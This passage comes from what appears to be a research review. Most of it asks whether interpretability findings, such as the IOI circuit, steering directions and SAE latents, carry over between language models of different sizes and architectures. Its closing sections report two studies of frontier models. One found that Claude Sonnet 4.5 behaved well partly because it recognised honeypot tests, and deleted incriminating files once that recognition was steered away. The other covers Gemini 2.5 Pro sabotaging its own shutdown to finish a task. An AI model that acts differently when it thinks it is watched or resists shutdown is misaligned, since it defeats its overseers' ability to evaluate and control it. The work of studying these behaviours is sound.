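reliance = effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads / effect of ablating every earlier head

with both effects measured only through the name movers. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, reliance was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It also stayed stable during training, even though individual heads didn't. One name mover in the 160-million-parameter model took up its role after 4 billion tokens and dropped it at 30 billion, without a matching fall in the model's performance.

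These correspondences are functional and relational, and both kinds have exceptions. The 160-million-parameter model solves IOI without the duplicate token heads that the larger ones use. Another kind of head lowers the logit of a name that has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, this works against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues called the head a negative name mover. In Pythia, the head helps because it mostly lowers the logit of the wrong name. A researcher who knew only the GPT-2 circuit would recognise the head in Pythia but misjudge its effect.

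Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. However, the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from five Pythia models show that parameter count is a poor measure of size here. The last column below is the number of connections in each model multiplied by the share in its circuit.

| Model | Attention heads | Connections in the model | Share in the circuit | Connections in the circuit |
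|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |

Pythia 1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia 410M but a third of the heads, because it is wider and shallower. Its circuit is also much smaller. In this table, circuit size follows the number of available parts more closely than the number of parameters. The comparison between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same number of layers and heads but different widths, is inconclusive. The 1.4B model has the smaller circuit, but the search used a looser threshold for it, and its circuit matched the model less closely. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three,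 which is more than the difference between these two circuits.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Tasks that a 160-million-parameter model can learn may be the ones whose circuits change least with size. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had studied a task too hard for a model that small. They examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D, where guessing would score 25%.

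| Size | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. The team studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter and left aside how it recalls the facts.

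The tools from the small-model studies worked on Chinchilla. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the team copied the activations of all 45 parts from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly chose the letter that was right for the first question. The most interesting heads, called *correct letter* heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's label and copy it. Earlier heads pass them information about which answer is right.

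Understanding what the heads respond to was harder. The feature they respond to is partly about position in a list and partly about the specific letters. The team could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions with no loss of performance, which suggested a simple feature such as "second item in a list". But when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

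This study shows that researchers can locate the last steps of a circuit in a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small. It doesn't show how the circuit changes with size, because the two smaller Chinchillas couldn't do the task and had no circuit to compare. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that only the largest Chinchilla could do it because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. The task doesn't require 70 billion parameters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B later answered such questions well enough to be included in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

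### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention a model uses affects what its circuits look like more than the number of parameters does.

In ordinary *multi-head attention*, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. *Grouped-query attention* saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still computes its own queries, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens, but they all copy from the same values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention designs, rates the resulting loss of flexibility as minor.

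A layer with h query heads and k sets of keys and values (*key-value heads*) shares each set among r = h/k query heads. Query head i uses set ⌊i/r⌋ (i/r rounded down). A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so r is 7, and the layer stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would with multi-head attention.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cut the model's performance by 80%.

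| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | n/a | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that the model itself knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts that its whole family knows | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia 160M couldn't do the induction task. Qwen needs fewer removals than Pythia in every comparison, and the number doesn't rise steadily with model size in either family. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. Most frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so they might be easier to study than people assume.

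### What one removal takes away

The counts for Pythia and Qwen aren't directly comparable, because removing a head in Pythia silences only that head, while in Qwen the removal acts on the shared key-value head and silences six or seven query heads at once. In Venkatesh's list of the most important IOI heads, the top five for Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer. These all use the same key-value head, so the five entries are the same removal.

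Counting query heads instead of removals makes Pythia look more concentrated on IOI. One removal silences 6 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the total is 2 in Pythia 1.4B and 3 in Pythia 6.9B. On induction, six removals could silence up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or fewer if some fall in the same group, against 22 in Pythia 1.4B. A large gap clearly remains only on facts, where the count at the middle size is 6 for Qwen and 36 or 50 for Pythia. Even there, the count for Pythia 6.9B is only 4 on the facts it can recall itself.

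The number of removals may matter most to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. But silencing seven heads together doesn't show which of them produces the behaviour, which an explanation would need to identify.

The IOI scores raise another doubt. Pythia 1.4B had a logit difference of only 0.41, which makes the right name about 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used very similar sentences on the slightly smaller Pythia 1B and measured a difference of 4.00, which makes the right name about 55 times as probable. If Venkatesh's models barely preferred the right name, a small disturbance would count as 80% damage.

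Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the same heads mattered most for facts the whole family knew and for facts the individual model knew. But the three Qwen models shared 230 facts, 70% to 86% of what each one knew, so the two sets of facts were mostly the same. The Pythia models shared only 84 facts, 24% of what the largest knew, which made the Pythia comparison a much harder test of stability.

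### Damage in the first layer

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive key-value head for both IOI and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on this layer's output. In the 1.5B model, one key-value head in layer 0 serves half of the layer's query heads, so removing it may break the model and hurt performance on any task.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the network, which caused no damage. This shows that removing a head isn't always harmful, but it doesn't rule out that removing any head from layer 0 is. In OLMo 1B, Xu found five heads that seemed to handle sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", all in layer 0, and ablating them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Ablating five other heads from layer 0, chosen at random, cut it by an average of 57.5 percentage points over ten draws, so most of the damage didn't depend on which heads were chosen.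 *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found something similar with much larger sets of heads. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability to exploit repetition.

Two simple checks are missing. One is whether removing the same key-value head also ruins induction or the prediction of ordinary text. The other is whether removing it does more damage than removing another key-value head from layer 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of other tasks, and that comparison would also work here. It is especially necessary where circuits overlap, as in the Gemma 2 models, where one method returned identical sets of parts for IOI and Boolean logic.

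The smallest Qwen model is less exposed to this objection because its decisive head for IOI is in the last layer, where little computation follows that the removal could disrupt. For fact recall, however, the paper gives conflicting counts for this model. The results table lists one removal, and the text says in one place that all three Qwen models need exactly one and in another that this model needs eight. This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that there is a sudden "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which fact recall depends on a single head. The circuit does become more concentrated if the smallest model needs eight removals, but if it needs only one, the count doesn't change, though the most important head still moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Either way, one model below the supposed transition and two above it are too few to show that the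 change is sudden.

### Different circuits at the same size

Comparing models of roughly the same size is a better way to show that size isn't decisive. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. Each uses about a billion parameters per token. The table gives the percentage-point change in IOI accuracy after ablating heads whose attention fits each role in the original circuit.

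| Model | Previous-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE | +26 | +1 | −18 |

Pythia's performance collapses without its previous-token heads, while the other two models do slightly or considerably better without theirs. The same ablation left Pythia's answers on the task about years unchanged, so it doesn't damage the model in general. The three models also differed on that task and on two others.

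The first row seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers important throughout the Pythia family. The results may differ because the two studies picked heads differently. Xu chose them by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required that ablating a head lower the logit difference. Xu's name movers do matter in combination, since removing them together with the S-inhibition heads made Pythia prefer the wrong name. Xu's set-up also calls for some caution, because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of the prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original IOI study.

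Grouped-query attention doesn't always produce a bottleneck either. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that all use grouped-query attention. The prompts listed sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ended with a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads mark each label with the kind of sentence it followed, and about 90 later heads look up the labels whose mark fits the new sentence. No single head was necessary, and none added more than 0.2 to the right label's lead in log-probability, so a lead of 1.3 takes at least seven heads.

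Venkatesh's removals act on key-value heads, and three of the 72 in the relevant layers carried about half of the information about which label was which. This is far from one head carrying everything, but it suggests that researchers who study such models should test key-value heads as well as query heads.

All three models used the same algorithm but implemented it differently. In Qwen3-4B, for example, two identifiable heads work out what kind of sentence the new one is, while the other two models spread that job over many heads. The same parts also appeared in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues had found that the same kinds of parts recur when model size changes, and Gao and Gao extend that finding to a newer model family and a harder task.

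### Separating size from architecture and training

The Pythia and Qwen3 studies suggest that, for tasks small models can already do, larger models in the same family contain the same kinds of parts in roughly the same arrangement. The number of parts and the layers they appear in may differ. Comparing models within a family keeps the training data and tokeniser the same, or nearly so. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also finds that predicting one model's circuit from another's works best within a family and between models of similar size.

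Even within a family, models of different sizes can differ in depth, width and number of heads at once. To learn which of these makes a circuit grow, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, because five or six Pythia models are too few to separate their effects statistically. An easier but partial remedy is to repeat the comparison in several families, as inneratom-ai did for the number of neurons a model needs per token.

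Xu's comparison supports the claim that a model's size doesn't determine its circuit, but it can't show what does, because the models differ in several ways at once. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe as well as attention, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded prompts on the factual task. Venkatesh acknowledges most of this and calls grouped-query attention the simplest explanation, but agrees that isolating its effect would require models that are otherwise matched.

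Such models are affordable to train. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models with each kind of attention on the same 15 billion tokens, with equal numbers of parameters, and found similar performance. Nobody looked for circuits in them, but 15 billion tokens should be enough for some to form, because Pythia's name movers appear within the first 8 billion. A proper test would require training several seeds of each kind, since Trott found that changing only the seed can move a head to another layer. It would also require silencing the same number of query heads in both kinds of model and measuring how much performance drops on unrelated tasks.

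Matched training wouldn't help researchers compare circuits for a behaviour that only large models have. A small model trained on the same data with the same design still has no circuit to compare if it can't do the task, as the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't.

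## Experiments that carry a finding from one model to another

Side-by-side comparisons can show that two models have similar parts. A stronger test is to take a direction, latent or circuit from one model and use it in another, which directly tests what Trott calls functional correspondence. If the transfer works, the second model probably has a similar mechanism. However, studying the first model may not have saved any work, because finding the same thing in the second model from scratch might have been just as easy.

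### A map between two models' activations

A direction from one model must be translated before it can be used in another, because the two residual streams usually differ in width, and even at equal width their coordinates do not correspond. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translated directions between 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 source-target pairs.

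For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models, saved the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a linear map:

target activation ≈ W × source activation + b

They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights in W. The fit needs only matching activations, so nobody has to label the prompts.

The researchers carried three tools through these maps. One was a direction that affects whether a chat model declines a request. Another scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question by how correct they look to the model. The last was a probe for whether a film review is positive. Each tool is a difference between two average activations, so b cancels out when both averages go through the map:

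(W × average₁ + b) − (W × average₂ + b) = W × (average₁ − average₂)

They compared each carried tool with one built in the target from the target's own labelled examples:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

If the target model's own direction raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and the direction carried over from another model raises it to 65%, recovery is 50%. For the refusal direction, the researchers measured the effect by how often the model refused harmless requests when they added the direction. For sentiment, they reported plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the target models' own probes.

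| Text used to fit the map | Declining requests | Science questions | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
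| 5,400 ordinary questions, random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

(TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A negative value means that the tool chose answers worse than the model's ordinary method did.)

The random directions are an important control because almost any large disturbance changes what a model does. They had no useful effect, so the transferred tools worked because of what they represent.

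Differences in size mattered little, except on the science questions. The direction about declining recovered 101% when transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, and 96% in reverse. On the science questions, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more, but the two smallest recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target. In those two models, the direction barely improved on the ordinary way of choosing answers, or made it worse, so there was little improvement to transfer.

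The 102% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the steering strength, and in one case the layer, by testing the target model's own direction, which someone without labels couldn't do. In Qwen2.5-72B, that direction had no effect halfway up the network but worked three-quarters of the way up. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the extra prompts and 67% without them.

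### Why the choice of text matters

The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% on that task, even though 600 of those questions came from the same science collection. The tool is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the prompts used to fit the map contained only questions. Recovery depends on whether the activations used to fit the map vary along the tool's direction, which Armstrong and colleagues call *coverage*.

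Suppose the source model has two dimensions and the tool is the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ridge regression multiplies each dimension by s / (s + λ), where s measures how much the fitting data vary along that dimension and λ is the penalty. With λ = 1, s = 9 in the first dimension and s = 0 in the second, the factors are 0.9 and 0. The tool shrinks to (0.54, 0), so its coverage, which is its remaining length divided by its original length of 1, is 0.54. Adding prompts that raise the second s to 9 would raise coverage to 0.9.

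Armstrong and colleagues prove that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant text, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own tool satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where c is coverage and κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the pair and the tool. With κ = 1, a coverage of 0.99 keeps the angle within about 8 degrees, while 0.88 allows 28. In practice κ is unknown without studying the target, so the formula works better as an explanation than as a guarantee. Still, coverage needs no labels from the target and gave a useful warning. For the direction about declining, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

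The same effect can make two models look less alike than they are. A map fitted on one subject, such as law or programming, predicted the target model's activations reasonably well on that subject, but on the other eight it did worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well as the nine separate maps.

Coverage may also explain some uneven results in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), which fitted similar maps between models of the same family using general web text. Vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to transfer better for common languages. The web text may have contained little of the rarer languages, but the study didn't test this explanation.

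### Neurons and latents that recur

Neurons are the simplest parts to match because they don't depend on a separately trained dictionary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five independently trained copies of GPT-2 small. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated best with its own over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other copy's activations. They counted a neuron as *universal* if the difference was at least 0.5.

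Only 5.7% of neurons passed late in training. The share depends heavily on the threshold (11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6), but at each threshold most neurons have no close counterpart, even in a model of the same design and size. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one clear function, those neurons might not recur, since two models can divide the same work differently.

Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than ablating all the others. This is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons. Much of the damage came from the first layer, where ablation can disrupt every later layer. The result needs replication before anyone uses it to choose which neurons to study.

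Latents recur more often than neurons, but matching them is harder because even two dictionaries for the same model can differ, as Paulo and Belrose found. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues paired latents from different models by how well their activations correlated. They dropped pairs that responded to punctuation, had no top word in common, or shared a latent with another pair. About 10% to 30% of pairs usually remained.

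They then tested whether the surviving latents are arranged similarly in the two models. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the best linear alignment scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195. The two models seem to share some latents and roughly how they are arranged, but the filtering kept the latents most likely to match.

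Chen and colleagues transferred whole SAEs from a small model to a larger one. They mapped the larger model's activation down to the small model's space, ran the SAE, and mapped the result back up. Because both maps are linear apart from a constant, these steps combine into a new SAE for the larger model. Without further training, this SAE worked poorly, leaving up to 42% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B's activations unexplained. One reason is that it can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has.

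Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, which would make sense if larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific concepts. A latent could also keep its role and gain another. One that helps to switch off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but also helped to activate a different head.

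A different approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models from different families, each with around a billion parameters. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all of them. Each model's latents are trained to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as that model's own. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

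Descriptions of latents carried over better than their causal effects. A description that was clear for at least one model usually fitted the others too, although when the team wrote one description per latent for all four models, only 17% of latents had one that clear. Scores for how much a latent affects the output had an average correlation of just 0.48 between models. A latent for the same topic can affect the output differently in two models, so a researcher who carries over a label still has to test what the latent does in the new model.

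The training partly creates this agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the models would share latents without that training. In a fairer test, the team froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated company that wasn't used in the original training. Reconstruction was as good as with Hunyuan's own SAE. But all these models are small, so the study gives little evidence about transfer to a large one.

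### Predicting a larger model's circuit

A circuit is harder to carry than a direction because it involves many parts at once. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* attempts it with a method called DFA. An existing attribution method first gives every attention head and MLP in the small model an importance score for a task. DFA then predicts a score for each part of the larger model:

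predicted scores = small model's scores × W

Each column of W says how much every part of the small model counts towards one part of the large one. To learn W, the researchers turn each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1 and run the larger model on a *corrupted* prompt, one with the relevant information changed. Each part's activation becomes

m × (activation on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (activation on the corrupted prompt)

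Training adjusts W to bring the larger model's output close to its output on the original prompt, and penalizes large values of m. Training does not use a known circuit in the larger model.

The six tasks were IOI, simple multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. In the most demanding version, the researchers trained W on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. An untrained W scores about 0.25, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1.

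Circuits predicted from Llama 3 1B for unseen tasks on the 3B model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 from running the attribution method directly on the 3B model. The next table covers the multiple-choice task and uses the best DFA result for each pair. Its last column shows the improvement over an untrained W as a share of the direct method's improvement.

| Models | Heads and MLPs | DFA | Direct method | Share of improvement |
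|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 528 to 700 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 528 to 1,056 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 700 to 1,056 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 360 to 364 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 360 to 612 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 364 to 612 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The paper's own recovery figures don't subtract the untrained score, which makes the Qwen results look better, at 28% to 33%.

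Transfer looks best from 1B to 3B mainly because the direct method does badly on the 3B model. DFA scored about the same on all three Llama pairs. Averaged over the six tasks, the direct method scored 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B model and 0.73 on the 8B model. These Llama results don't support the paper's suggestion that small models may give cleaner importance scores than large ones.

The paper suggests that results elsewhere were weaker because larger models may spread a computation over more parts, and because Qwen2.5 may organise its parts differently or give noisier scores. The number of parts can't be the whole explanation, since the two smallest Qwen models have almost the same number of parts, yet transfer between them was among the worst. DFA also failed on IOI in GPT-2, where circuits are best understood. From GPT-2 small to medium, it scored no better than an untrained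 W, while the direct method scored 1.42.

The Llama results show some real transfer. Shuffling the small model's scores before the prediction reduced the result for addition from 0.51 to 0.34, so the prediction depended on which parts of the small model were important. On the easy science questions, though, shuffling reduced the result only from 0.47 to 0.40, so most of that result probably came from what W had learned about the larger model in general.

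### The convergence hypothesis

If models become more alike as they grow, findings should transfer more easily between large ones. In 2024 Huh and co-authors proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and that chance score grows roughly in proportion to the network's width divided by the number of examples. Depth also raises the chance score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. There are 144 such comparisons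 between two 12-layer networks and 6,400 between two 80-layer networks.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which example in one network was paired with which in the other, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. If one network places two examples close together, another tends to do so too, although the distances don't match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbours and of overall structure also differ in what they compare, so it isn't clear how to interpret the contrast.

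In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. The models diverged early in training, and only the larger ones became more alike again later. This suggests that a single small model may be less typical of models trained the same way than a single large one. However, models with similar outputs can still compute them differently.

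Directions can carry over between models without the models becoming more alike as they grow, because the models can already be similar. Armstrong and colleagues found strong similarity between their models even on one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues criticise, with a score of 0.84 at middle depth and 0.01 after shuffling. Whether a particular tool carries over depends more on whether the two models correspond on the text where the tool works.

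### What carrying a finding saves

Directions have the best record of transfer between models, but they are also the simplest to transfer, since a direction is a single vector and a circuit may have hundreds of parts. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test SAE latents or circuits, which may need a different kind of map between models.

| Target | Strongest evidence that it transfers | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
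| Direction or probe | Matches or nearly matches the target's own, from 1B to 72B | A few dozen labels at most |
| Latent | Clear descriptions often fit four 1B models | Part of the cost of training or labelling a dictionary |
| Circuit | Matches a weak direct method from Llama 3 1B to 3B | Possibly some, if one map serves many tasks |

The direction about declining is the clearest example of a mechanism that transfers without saving work. With 16 prompts of each kind to help fit the map, the direction carried over from the source model recovered 103%. A direction built in the target model from the same prompts recovered 97%, and the only labelling it needed was sorting the prompts into two kinds. The transfer is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but a researcher who only wanted the direction could have skipped the source model.

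The other two tools did save some labels. The carried direction for science questions was about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model. A sentiment probe carried with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews beat one built from 10 labelled reviews by 9 percentage points, but one built from 25 labelled reviews did better. Few projects would choose a small model to avoid labelling 25 examples. Carrying a tool between models would be more valuable if researchers could make clean examples for only one model, such as one they had trained to conceal something, but none of these experiments tried that.

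Transferring latents between models can save computation. Chen and colleagues initialised an SAE for Pythia 160M with a translated SAE from Pythia 70M and reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than with random initialisation. This figure includes the computation for the map between the models but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. For small dictionaries, the map took more computation than it saved. A shared dictionary could also spare researchers from describing every latent again for each new model, at least where the first description was clear.

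Learning W still requires running the larger model many times, so DFA can save compute only if researchers reuse W for many tasks. Even then, it replaces attribution patching, which already takes less compute than many other ways to find a circuit and gave much better circuits on most of the larger models.

All these methods need the target model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on a closed frontier model. A company could use them on its own models, but only for something the smaller model already has.

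## Investigations of behaviour in frontier models

Some projects start with a behaviour that a company doesn't want in its model. Researchers use whatever helps to explain it, such as the model's written reasoning, edited prompts, steering vectors or tools that read activations. They look for features only where these might explain the behaviour, and so far they have hardly used circuits.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests it recognised

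Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in invented situations where it could do something *misaligned*, meaning something harmful or dishonest that its developers don't want. One set of 100 *honeypot* prompts gives the model a motive and an opportunity, such as a maintenance window in which it could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action on about 11% of these prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on none, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025).

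But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how much of the improvement depended on this recognition, including when the model didn't mention it.

The team first compared the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran both on the same scenarios and ranked SAE latents by how much their average activation had grown from the snapshot to the finished model. Several latents for fake or fictional content were in the top ten. The team measured activations only on the prompt for the honeypots, so the model's own remarks about a test couldn't have caused the increase.

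The team then collected 14 directions that might represent the recognition. Four were latents from this comparison, including "fake or suspicious content". Six were latents they found in other ways, such as checking what was active when the model called something a test. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example:

v = (activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario.") − (activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario.")

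During the tests, they subtracted a multiple of one direction from the activations h at every token:

h′ = h − αv

They set the strength α by trial and error, because a small value has no visible effect and a large one produces garbled text.

| Model and direction subtracted | Remarks about a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, none | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, each of the 14 chosen directions | Significantly fewer in every case | Mostly 0% or 1–5%, at most 8–9% |
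| Sonnet 4.5, each of ten random SAE latents | A smaller drop | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, none | n/a | About 11% |

In one scenario, Claude normally refused to delete incriminating files. When the team subtracted a direction for being in a test rather than a conversation, Claude deleted them. Claude hadn't mentioned a test in its normal answer, which suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had influenced its refusal.

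### How much the steering result supports

The random directions are a good control for the ten SAE latents, since the team gave all these vectors the same length. They are a weaker control for the prompt pairs, whose vectors varied in length. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, so it shouldn't be read as the typical effect of suppressing test awareness.

The effect of steering also depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, unsteered Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on being tested and never misbehaved. Steering it produced misaligned actions on only one or a few of these prompts, while unsteered Sonnet 4 took such actions on more than 40%. On a set of prompts about financial crime, steering Sonnet 4.5 produced no misaligned actions.

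Anthropic considers two less interesting explanations. The directions might represent something about ethics as well as tests, though neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' labels refer to good or bad conduct. Steering may also have made the model careless. In the file-deletion example, the model deleted the files without reasoning about the decision, whereas it usually does reason about such decisions when it misbehaves without steering.

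The team also tested whether the latents matter when nobody intervenes on them. They used the earlier snapshot because the finished model gave too few responses without a remark about a test. They took 1,000 responses and looked at those without such a remark. The activity of four latents predicted, weakly but better than chance, which of these were misaligned. The latents therefore seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

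The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This could be true even if the model wasn't scheming, because recognising a test might prompt it to apply its principles. Nobody traced the circuit through which this recognition affects the model's choice of action.

Ten of the 14 directions in this case were SAE latents, although the case is known as a success for the simplest method. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, credits the result to the difference between a single pair of prompts, and one pair was enough in the file-deletion example. The latents also showed that signals for fake content had grown during training, without anyone having to propose that concept first. The discovery wasn't blind, though, because the model had already written that it recognised the tests.

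### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown command

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. The company's interpretability team did the work, but relied on reading the model's written reasoning and changing the instructions and the set-up.

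In the team's version of the experiment, Gemini uses a command to fetch maths problems one at a time and has to submit all the answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. To comply, Gemini has to make that request immediately, so it never submits the answers. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
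|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| The same, plus advance notice to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

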